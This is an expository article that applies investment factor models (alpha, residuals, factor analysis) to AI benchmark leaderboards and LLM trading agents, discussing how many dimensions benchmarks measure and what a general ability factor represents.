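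Closely related tests can cause the same problem. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) left out the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K when predicting GSM8K scores, and also when predicting simple arithmetic tasks, because GSM8K may already cover the skills those tasks need. How much to leave out depends on the claim. If an analyst predicts a coding score with other coding tests left in, the residual shows whether the model does better on that test than on similar ones. To find out whether the model is better at coding than at other things, the analyst has to leave out all the coding tests.

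Predictions of this kind are useful but rough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of a model's scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. Half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used similar methods for 54 benchmark measures, mostly of AI agents, and its predictions were typically off by about 6.3 points.

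### Two models that both score 80%

Suppose models D and E each solve 400 tasks on a 500-item coding test, a score of 80%. Their scores on other benchmarks predict 76% for D and 82% for E. D's residual is +4 points, or 20 more tasks than predicted, and E's is −2 points, or 10 fewer. On the logit scale, the residuals are +0.23 and −0.13.

| Reading | D's +4 points | E's −2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | D is better at coding than models with similar scores elsewhere | E is worse at coding than such models |
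| Luck | D happened to get tasks that suited it | E happened to get tasks that did not |
| Unmeasured factor | D had seen some of the answers, or was used to the format | E lost points to the format, or leaked answers had raised its other scores |
| Poor prediction | 76% was too low an estimate | 82% was too high an estimate |

A residual of 4 points is smaller than the typical prediction error in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, so it is weak evidence by itself. Their scores also come from many sources with different test setups. They note that the same model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs, and by more than 5 points with a different harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and collects its answers). A better harness could therefore account for D's whole residual.

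Researchers disagree about how to interpret residuals. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On the image-based benchmark GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different skills. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead uses factor analysis to separate what benchmarks have in common from "task-specific noise". The calculation alone doesn't show whether a residual reflects skill or noise. OpenAI later found that its own models, as well as Anthropic's and Google's, had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, so a positive residual there could also reflect memorization.

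D and E still solved the same number of tasks. D's worse scores elsewhere give someone who needs a model for exactly this kind of work little reason to prefer it.

### Factors that nobody can buy

Sharpe chose indexes that an investor could track cheaply, so the investor had no reason to pay a manager for the same return. General ability has no equivalent of an index fund, so someone who wants it has to obtain a capable model.

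AI factors are also less certain than the market's return, which anyone can look up. Most factors in leaderboard studies are latent, and adding or removing benchmarks can change them.

There is also less data on AI models than on funds. The 2,604 scores average 31 per model, compared with the 273 months in Fama and French's sample. A fund reports a return every month, but developers can choose which benchmark results to publish, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that popular models and popular benchmarks were overrepresented. A fixed version of a model also has no history. Next year's returns can show whether a fund's advantage lasts, but running the same test on a model again can only reduce the effect of luck. The nearest equivalent to another year of returns is a new benchmark for the same skill.

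Finally, Sharpe's model assumes that the residuals of different funds are uncorrelated, so that the factors account for everything the funds have in common. Models from one developer often share training data and methods. If all of a company's models score higher than predicted on the same coding test, the cause may be one shared influence that the factor model lacks, so the results are not independent signs of skill.

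### Why a model-wide alpha disappears

A fund's alpha is its average advantage over all months, so one might hope to find a model's average advantage over all benchmarks. With a single general factor, the equation would be

score − benchmark mean = loading × general ability + α + residual

Suppose every benchmark has a loading of 10 and a model scores 20 points above the mean on all of them. Its general ability could be 2 with an alpha of 0, or 1 with an alpha of 10. Both explanations fit every score equally well, and adding benchmarks with the same loading would not show which is correct.

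Fund analysts can separate the two because the market's return varies. Alpha is a fund's expected return above that of bills in a month when the market only matches bills. The market beats bills in some months and trails them in others, so the data fall on both sides of the point where alpha is measured. The equivalent for a model would be its lead on a benchmark with a loading of zero.

No such benchmark appears in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data. All 133 benchmarks load on the first factor in the same direction, with loadings between 0.042 and 0.097. If the loadings were equal, each would be 0.087. Loadings that differ by a factor of about two could in principle separate ability from alpha, but the estimate would depend on extrapolating well below the lowest one. Noise in a benchmark can also lower its loading, which makes the extrapolation even less reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictor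 doesn't separate the two. It starts from each model's average standardized score, so any advantage a model has on every benchmark becomes part of its general level.

Subtracting a model's average lead over other models leaves only its relative strengths and weaknesses. For example, a model might be average on four equally weighted benchmarks, two of them in coding. If further training raises both coding scores by 10 points and changes nothing else, the model's average lead becomes 5 points. Its residuals are then +5 on each coding benchmark and −5 on each of the other two, even though it has not become worse at anything. A negative residual alone therefore does not show that a model lost an ability or that its developer neglected one.

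Even general ability has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues note that adding the same number to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to zero and measure everything else relative to it.

### Training compute as a passive alternative

To recover a model-wide alpha, analysts need a reference from outside the score matrix. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Analysts would then compare the model's score with the score that developers usually get with the same amount of compute.

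Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated such a relationship for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language-model ability, after a correction for guessing:

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

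Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the logit, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation between models, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% was unexplained.

Compute does not depend on the benchmark results, so a model can beat its prediction on every benchmark. Alpha then measures how efficiently a developer turned compute into performance, rather than how capable the model is. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top-scoring models of the first and last periods, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, but the residual fell by 1.3 on the logit scale because GPT-4.5 used thousands of times as much compute. Someone who used this alpha to choose the more capable of the two would pick Llama 2 70B.

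The analyst also has to decide whether alpha should include the developer's skill. If the reference includes the developer effect, the residual compares a model with others from the same company. If it includes only compute and release period, alpha also contains the effect of the developer's methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. Some of this apparent efficiency may come from an exposure that the regression omits. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the small model's compute figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

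Companies rarely publish the training compute for proprietary models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for some of them. Excluding those models did not change the main pattern. They also excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering, because they had no data on that extra compute. This seriously limits current comparisons, since 51 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection are reasoning models.

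Ruan and colleagues use a more concrete reference, Meta's Llama 2 family. They calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model's performance. If it would have needed ten times what the given model used, that model's developer was ten times as efficient as Meta was with Llama 2. Within a family, general capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), so the comparison is fairly precise within Llama 2's range. For a much stronger model, the comparison requires guessing how a larger Llama 2 would have performed.

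Neither reference is quite equivalent to an index fund. A buyer cannot get a finished model with compute alone, because training also takes data and expertise. For a company choosing a coding assistant, a more useful reference may be the best model it could download for free and run at the same cost. Comparing against that model would show what the company gains by paying for another, although the answer would change with every new release.

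### Trading agents

Analysts can apply the fund methods directly to AI trading agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose which stocks to buy and sell. A trading agent has a portfolio with daily returns, and many of the factors are returns on index funds that its owner could have bought instead.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models from four companies in simulations of three periods in the US stock market: the 2022 decline, the crash and recovery of 2020, and the rising market of 2026 up to November. The agents could choose among 56 large companies, made decisions every fifth trading day and paid realistic trading costs. They saw headlines only after publication. Wang regressed the daily returns from each of 91 runs on factors for the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum.

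No run had a statistically significant alpha. The largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, measured by summing the absolute values of its components. A model can lose less than the market and still have a negative alpha. With company names hidden, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 3.7% in 2022, while an S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. The model had kept much of its money in cash, so its market exposure was only 0.29, and its average alpha was −3.0% a year.

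A single run is weak evidence for or against an advantage. Its alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% to reach significance. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The average over all runs is much more informative, and it indicates that any general advantage is small.

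Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents' actual decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. This supports the regression result without relying on the same four factors. The list of stocks should, if anything, have helped the agents, because it contains companies that are large today and so had done well since 2020. But the models were small or mid-sized, used one general prompt and had only public information, so the result is weaker evidence about stronger models or agents with a tested signal of their own.

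Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten leading models in a benchmark called KTD-Fin. The agents traded stocks from the CSI300, an index of Chinese companies, between January 2024 and April 2026. Zhu and colleagues knew what each agent held, so they did not have to infer its exposures from its returns. For each day they ran a regression across all the stocks:

stock return = common return + Σₖ [stock's style(k) × style return(k)] + stock residual

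An agent's selection alpha for the day is the sum of its stocks' residuals, each multiplied by the stock's share of the portfolio. The table gives the totals for four of the ten agents, averaged over repeated runs.

| Agent's model | Portfolio return | Selection alpha | Style | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3% | −0.7% | 29.2% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 0.2% | 16.6% | 35.0% |
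| GPT-5.5 | 36.9% | −14.9% | 11.8% | 40.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7% | −77.8% | 22.0% | 32.1% |

Five of the ten agents beat the index in their median run, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and its 0.2% over more than two years is negligible. Exposure explains why most agents made money but not why some did so much better than others, since selection alpha varied by 78 points between agents and the style part by only 17.

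The very negative alphas may not all reflect poor stock picking. The four agents with the worst alphas also traded the most, with annual turnover of 73 to 101 times the portfolio. Zhu and colleagues define the three parts to add up to the portfolio's return, so any trading costs in that return count as selection. They also list the alphas without standard errors, so the small differences near the top of the ranking may be luck.

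KTD-Fin also replaces company names and dates with aliases to keep models from relying on memory. A model that remembers which stocks rose in 2024 could otherwise buy them and earn a high alpha, because none of the market factors represents memory. To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stocks and dates from the masked data. Even the best model identified both in only 1.5% of cases, though it was allowed five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days on the date.

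Masking company names changed how one model, Step-3.5-Flash, explained its trades. With real names, it called a company a "liquor leader", although its data contained only prices and trading volumes. With aliases, it cited recent returns and volatility. When it received no market data at all, it still traded on real names but kept everything in cash with aliases. With its full research tools, its median return was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with aliases, so its memory of the companies does not seem to have improved its returns.

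Wang found something similar in 43 pairs of runs, each with one run that used real company names and one that didn't. Real names raised the average return by 1.3 percentage points and market exposure by 0.21, but did not produce more significant alphas. GPT-5.6 Luna had nonetheless memorized information about the period. When Wang asked it how individual stocks had moved in 2022, without providing any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. In the trading runs, recognizing the companies mainly led the agents to hold more stock.

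## How many independent dimensions do leaderboards contain?

A model's residual depends on how many factors the analyst has already subtracted. If the analyst subtracts only general ability, a model that is unusually good at code has positive residuals on most coding benchmarks. If the analyst also subtracts a coding factor, that factor accounts for most of the advantage and the residuals shrink. Studies of language-model leaderboards have counted between one and eight factors. They examined different models and benchmarks and used different methods of counting.

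### Components and factors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds weighted sums of the benchmark scores, with the squares of each sum's weights adding up to 1. The first component is the sum that varies most between models. The second is the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Analysts usually rescale each benchmark to a variance of 1 beforehand, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, p. A component's variance is its eigenvalue, and dividing it by p then gives the component's share of the total variance.

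The more strongly the benchmarks correlate, the larger the first component. If every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

first eigenvalue = 1 + (p − 1) × r

each other eigenvalue = 1 − r

If six benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first eigenvalue is 3.5, so the first component accounts for 3.5 / 6, or 58%, of the variation.

Factor analysis tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. With one factor and rescaled scores,

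correlation(i, j) = loading(i) × loading(j)

A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor. The rest, called its uniqueness, contains noise and any skill that no other benchmark in the table measures. In the example each loading is √0.5, so the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. PCA's figure is 8 points higher because, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) explains, a component mixes variance specific to single benchmarks with the shared variance. With 40 benchmarks instead of six, the first component would account for 51%, so the choice of method affects the largest dimension mainly on leaderboards with few benchmarks.

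The smaller dimensions can differ more. *From Benchmarks to Skills* applied both methods to the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. Model rankings on matching components and factors correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. The paper favors factor analysis, partly because models' average factor scores correlated at 0.73 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, while their average component scores correlated at only 0.28. But this comparison covers only 13 models, and a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86.

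### When to stop counting

PCA can produce as many components as there are benchmarks, so analysts need a rule for how many to keep. An old one, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does. But tables of random numbers also produce eigenvalues above 1.

Parallel analysis corrects for components that arise by chance. The analyst generates many random tables with the same numbers of models and benchmarks as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. A real component counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues in the same position. In *One Capability or Many?*, which studies economic benchmarks for AI, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data. The second was 0.91, against 1.57, so only the first component counted.

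This test can miss a real second factor when the first is very strong. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a large first eigenvalue leaves little for the rest. If the first component explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, the other nine eigenvalues add up to 2.5. The second eigenvalue in random data is above 1, so a real second factor would pass only if it explained more than 40% of the remaining variance.

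Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, avoid a cut-off by computing an "effective dimensionality" from all the components' shares of the variance:

effective dimensionality = 1 / Σₖ share(k)²

Five equal components give an effective dimensionality of 5, while three components with 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance give 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5. Sha and Zhao treat the result as an upper bound and use it to spot redundant benchmarks, but they warn against reading it as a literal count of abilities. When one component dominates, the effective dimensionality provides little information beyond that component's share of the variance. For example, if the first component has 75.6% of the variance, the effective dimensionality can be at most 1 / 0.756², or 1.75.

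A more practical approach is to hide some of the scores, predict them with one factor, then two, then three, and keep the number of factors that gives the smallest error. The first factors capture real structure, but eventually additional ones fit noise and the predictions get worse. The best number for prediction therefore depends on how much data there is. A sparse table may support only two factors even if the models differ in ten ways.

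### Why the names of factors are interpretations

Even when analysts agree on the number of factors, the scores do not determine which factors they are. In the notation B = LF + E, let R be any matrix that turns or mirrors the factor axes without stretching them, so that R times its transpose Rᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

LF = L(RRᵀ)F = (LR)(RᵀF)

The new loadings LR and the new positions RᵀF predict the same scores as the old ones. The next table shows this with invented loadings on two tests and one model's positions.

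| Version | Factor | Loading of algebra test | Loading of reading test | Model's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General ability | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | Leaning towards mathematics | 6 | −6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Mathematics | 10 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Language | 0 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

Both versions predict that the model will score 11 points above average in algebra and 5 above average in reading. The first describes a generally able model that is stronger in mathematics, while the second does not include general ability. No amount of data on these two tests could show which description is right.

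Analysts usually choose a rotation that makes the loadings easy to read. Varimax, a popular choice, keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading to be either large or close to zero. *One Capability or Many?* warns that on data with a strong general factor, varimax spreads the shared variance over several artificially independent factors, so that none of them looks general. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, and a general factor could explain those correlations.

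Naming the factors requires further interpretation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* used two language models to propose names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. One factor was named "Social / Ethical Judgment", although its strongest positive loading was only 0.38, on a test of recognizing toxic comments. The factor accounts for 0.38², or 14%, of the variance in that test's scores.

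### Three factors, one factor and eight

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests, and found three factors. It chose that number with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity, and used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate. The factors were comprehension (33% of the variance); language modelling, or next-word prediction (31%); and reasoning (17%).

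The result was shaky because there were so few models. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, the three-factor model reached only 0.70. However, a second, Bayesian analysis produced similar groups of tasks. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, also tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). This is fairly good evidence of at least two separate dimensions in those models. It may not apply to a leaderboard where every model has had instruction tuning, because the data would lack that contrast.

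A year later, Ilić and Gignac reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-copies until 591 were left, and compared them on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

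Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted poorly. Ilić and Gignac cite research in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. Their final model had a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. They added the last link after seeing where the model failed to fit, so its good final fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the whole model in advance.

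Later studies have mostly supported a dominant first factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Sha and Zhao examined 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks freely downloadable models, and found an effective dimensionality of 1.66. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted hidden scores with the smallest errors when they used two factors, for both raw scores and logits.

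*From Benchmarks to Skills* is the outlier, with eight factors. They are fairly stable. When the researchers repeatedly left out 30% of the models, each factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. But this stability doesn't show that eight is the right number, and the paper doesn't claim that it is. The results also don't rule out a strong general factor, because the analysis assumed that the eight factors were uncorrelated.

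The second dimension is less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second had positive weights on benchmarks in which models operate software or play a factory-building game, and negative weights on two tests of vision and one of very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

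Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar pattern. Four of the top five models on their second component were Claude models, and competition mathematics was again at the opposite end. But web search tests were at that end too, whereas the agent tasks in Epoch AI's analysis were on Claude's side. The two data sets also overlap, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some of their data from Epoch AI. A difference between developers' priorities still seems real, but exactly what it consists of depends on the benchmarks in the table.

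The general pattern extends to robotics. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of skills that robots need, such as judging distances and pointing to free space in an image. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.487. The first component accounted for 55.2% of the variance, close to the 53% expected if every correlation had that average value. Models' scores on this component correlated at 0.95 with their general ability on nine tests unrelated to robotics. Even so, any eleven of the tests together typically predicted only about half of the variance in the twelfth, and they predicted 32% for a test of questions about everyday scenes.

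Results for agents are similar but rest on fewer models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* covers 54 benchmarks but only eight models, each with two harnesses. One factor explained most of the variation, and the harnesses added a second direction. Each benchmark outside a selected set of 12 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one in the set, though a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variation in ranks unshared. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), estimates of model quality from several pooled agent benchmarks also agreed well with four benchmarks outside the pool. Its authors say this doesn't prove that a universal, one-dimensional agent ability exists.

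### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Size of the table | Rule | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | fit against simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 models, 44 tasks | eigenvalue above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores, up to 39 benchmarks | parallel analysis | 1, perhaps 2 |
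| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 models, 6 benchmarks | effective dimensionality | 1.66 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | error on hidden scores | 2 |

An analysis can only find dimensions that its benchmarks measure. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, and three of those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Such near-copies enlarge the first factor. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, removing the knowledge test MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, because another benchmark ranks models almost identically. Removing IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, changed it by 0.30.

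*Submodular Benchmark Selection* counted the components needed to reach 90% of the variance in three tables of scores. It found two for the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 56 tasks that test numerical representations of text, and eight for 114 benchmarks merged from nine leaderboards. A wider choice of tests might raise the count. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual puzzles from human intelligence testing, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher.

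However, the categories that benchmark makers use are a poor guide to the number of dimensions. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different ones. Separate abilities would make correlations higher within categories, as they are here, but the difference is small.

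The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores in mathematics and multistep reasoning had a correlation of 0.50. In a subset of 188 better-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64. A group that ranges from very weak to very strong models usually has a larger first factor.

Different stopping rules, which determine how many factors to keep, can give different answers for the same table of scores. Sha and Zhao analyzed the results of 153 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks. The effective dimensionality was 29, but only eight components exceeded the level expected from shuffled data. When the researchers split the models into random halves, only two or three components reappeared in both. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across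 Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three passed a parallel analysis, and the best number for prediction was sometimes two and sometimes more than three. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), different criteria gave either two or three factors for the same eight ability measures.

A fixed target for variance explained is especially hard to interpret. The 85% target in *From Benchmarks to Skills* requires adding factors until they explain that much of the variance, even if some of it is noise. Parallel analysis tends to keep too few factors when one is very strong. The difference between finding eight factors and finding one is therefore partly due to how readily each rule keeps factors.

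**Missing scores.** Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for only 23.3% of the cells in their table. They used two factors to fill in the rest before computing the components described above, and a table filled in that way will look two-dimensional. They also checked smaller tables with no gaps, in which two components accounted for 91% to 98% of the variance. But the table with the most benchmarks had 13 benchmarks and only six models. After subtracting the benchmark averages, six models can differ in at most five directions, so it is less surprising that two directions cover most of the variation. Another table had 42 models but only four benchmarks.

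Missing scores also make correlations unreliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two benchmarks often share only 5 to 12 models. With eight shared models, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.95. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* therefore classes a smaller version of their collection as too sparse to estimate its correlations well. The two-factor result is good evidence about what the public scores can predict, but weaker evidence about how many abilities the models have.

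Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this method makes Claude models look more alike than their real scores would. That could explain some of the second component, although nobody seems to have tested it.

**Averages and single answers.** MMLU-Pro has 14 subject categories. When Sha and Zhao used the category averages, the effective dimensionality was 1.1, but it rose to 6.8 when they used 12,257 individual questions. Much of the difference is probably luck. Suppose that any two coding tasks correlate at 0.25, which is about the average size of the correlations in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If the tasks all measure one ability, the averages of two separate sets of 100 tasks will correlate at

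100 × 0.25 / (1 + 99 × 0.25) = 0.97

Luck in single answers largely cancels out in the averages, but it remains when the answers are analyzed individually, where it spreads over many small components and raises the effective dimensionality. Pass-or-fail marks also weaken the correlations between easy and hard tasks. Sha and Zhao estimate that correcting for this would roughly halve their effective dimensionality values.

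Averaging can hide real skills too. If only a few questions in each category require careful reading of tables, a model's skill at this will hardly affect any category average. Finer data do not always produce more dimensions, however. On a benchmark that tests the use of software functions, the second component explained 26% of the variance in category averages but only 5% of the variance in individual task scores.

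### What a typical error of five points leaves unexplained

A factor that accounts for most of the variance can still leave large errors for individual models, because much of the variance comes from the gap between weak and strong models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, so the unexplained part of the scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points (20 × √0.344).

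Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict scores more accurately than that, using two factors and each model's average level, with a median error of 4.6 points. The error fell to 3.93 points when they predicted from a well-chosen set of five benchmarks, and it was 4.83 points for newly released models with five known scores. These predictions are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one and may save a developer from running an expensive test whose result is nearly certain.

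These predictions are of little use for choosing between two leading models. If the errors were normally distributed, a median absolute error of 4.6 points would correspond to a standard deviation of 6.8. If the errors for two models were also independent, the predicted difference between them would have a standard deviation of 6.8 × √2, or 9.6 points. For models really 3 points apart, the prediction would then put the better one first only about 62% of the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their method preserves 92.1% of pairwise rankings, but that figure allows a margin of five points, which is larger than many of the differences that interest buyers.

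Some of this error comes from shifts in a model's score between runs and harnesses, which other benchmarks cannot predict. These shifts would make up about 19% of the error variance if their standard deviation were 3 points, and 54% if it were 5. The rest would include mistakes in estimating the factors from a sparse table, leaked answers, and real skills that only one or two benchmarks measure.

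Rankings across a wide range of models are easier to predict than scores. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried to predict results on eight agent benchmarks from selected tasks. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 in every test, but the R² for the scores fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

Models at the top of a leaderboard may differ in more ways than those in the middle. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 models by average score and examined 500 at a time. The effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the best models come from developers with different training priorities.

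The choice of benchmarks and weights can change which model ranks first. The leader under equal weights ranked only 441st in mathematics, and it lost first place in 38% of the 10,000 random sets of weights that Sha and Zhao drew for the six benchmarks.

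## What does the dominant common factor represent?

On most leaderboards, one factor accounts for at least half of the variation in scores, and analysts usually call it general ability. Psychologists have argued about such factors since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single cause, called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes two alternatives. Each test may draw on many small mental processes, some of which it shares with other tests, or separate abilities may help one another develop. On either account, the factor is a real statistical pattern that doesn't correspond to anything inside a person.

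The same question arises for AI models, but it has more possible answers because developers choose each model's size and training data.

| Reading | Why scores rise together | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every task draws on it | Training that improves one skill also improves unrelated ones, including skills no developer worked on |
| Size, compute and release date | Larger and newer models do better at everything | The factor shrinks among models of similar size and age |
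| Broad effort by developers | Developers work on many separate skills at once | Models do badly on tests of skills that developers ignored |
| Overlap between tests | Most tests require reading, following instructions and answering in a set format | Training in one of these shared requirements raises scores on many tests |

Several of these interpretations could be true together. For example, training compute might build up a single general ability, in which case the factor would represent both. Which interpretation is correct still affects what an analyst removes by subtracting the factor. If the factor represents one ability, the residuals show special skills, but if it represents broad effort, subtracting it removes part of every skill the developer worked on.

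### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI asks whether the general factor is "deep" or "contingent". In a deep world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only improve its models at everything at once. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the others. Developers improve them all anyway because customers want models that can do many things.

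AI systems have shown both narrow and broad capability. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Large language models learned to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Scores alone cannot show whether we are in a deep world or a contingent one. Suppose one developer puts twice as much work into its model as another. In a deep world, all the extra work goes into one ability, which raises ten benchmark scores. In a contingent world, the developer divides the extra work among ten abilities, and the same ten scores could rise by the same amounts. The two score matrices would then be identical, so no factor analysis could distinguish the two worlds.

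Epoch AI treats its second component, on which Claude models stood out, as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. This may be stronger evidence, although such material could also improve a model at other things.

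A better test would use a benchmark of something unusual, with no leaked answers, and check whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models fail them, which would make narrow abilities look more common than they are. The visual puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used come close to such a test. Scores on them had a near-zero correlation with scores on standard benchmarks, which fits a contingent world, though few models were tested.

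The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. In a deep world, a high general score is a good reason to expect a model to handle a new kind of work, but in a contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer trained the model on something similar. Progress in a contingent world would also depend more on money, because developers would have to pay to improve each skill separately.

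### How the choice of models changes the factor

The strength of a general factor depends on how much the models in the table differ in scale. Suppose that two skills each equal a model's scale plus an independent part with a standard deviation of 1:

skill₁ = scale + u₁

skill₂ = scale + u₂

Scale is the only thing the two skills share, so

correlation = variance of scale / (variance of scale + 1)

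If scale has a standard deviation of 2 among the models, the correlation is 4 / 5, or 0.8. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. With ten skills of this kind, the difference is large:

| Standard deviation of scale | Correlation between skills | First component's share of the variance | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 28% | 7.4 |

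An analyst would probably conclude from the first group of models that the ten benchmarks measure almost the same thing, and from the second that they measure many things. Yet the skills arise in the same way in both groups, and the independent parts are equally large. A public leaderboard with models from one billion to over a hundred billion parameters resembles the first group, while the current leading models someone might choose among are more like the second.

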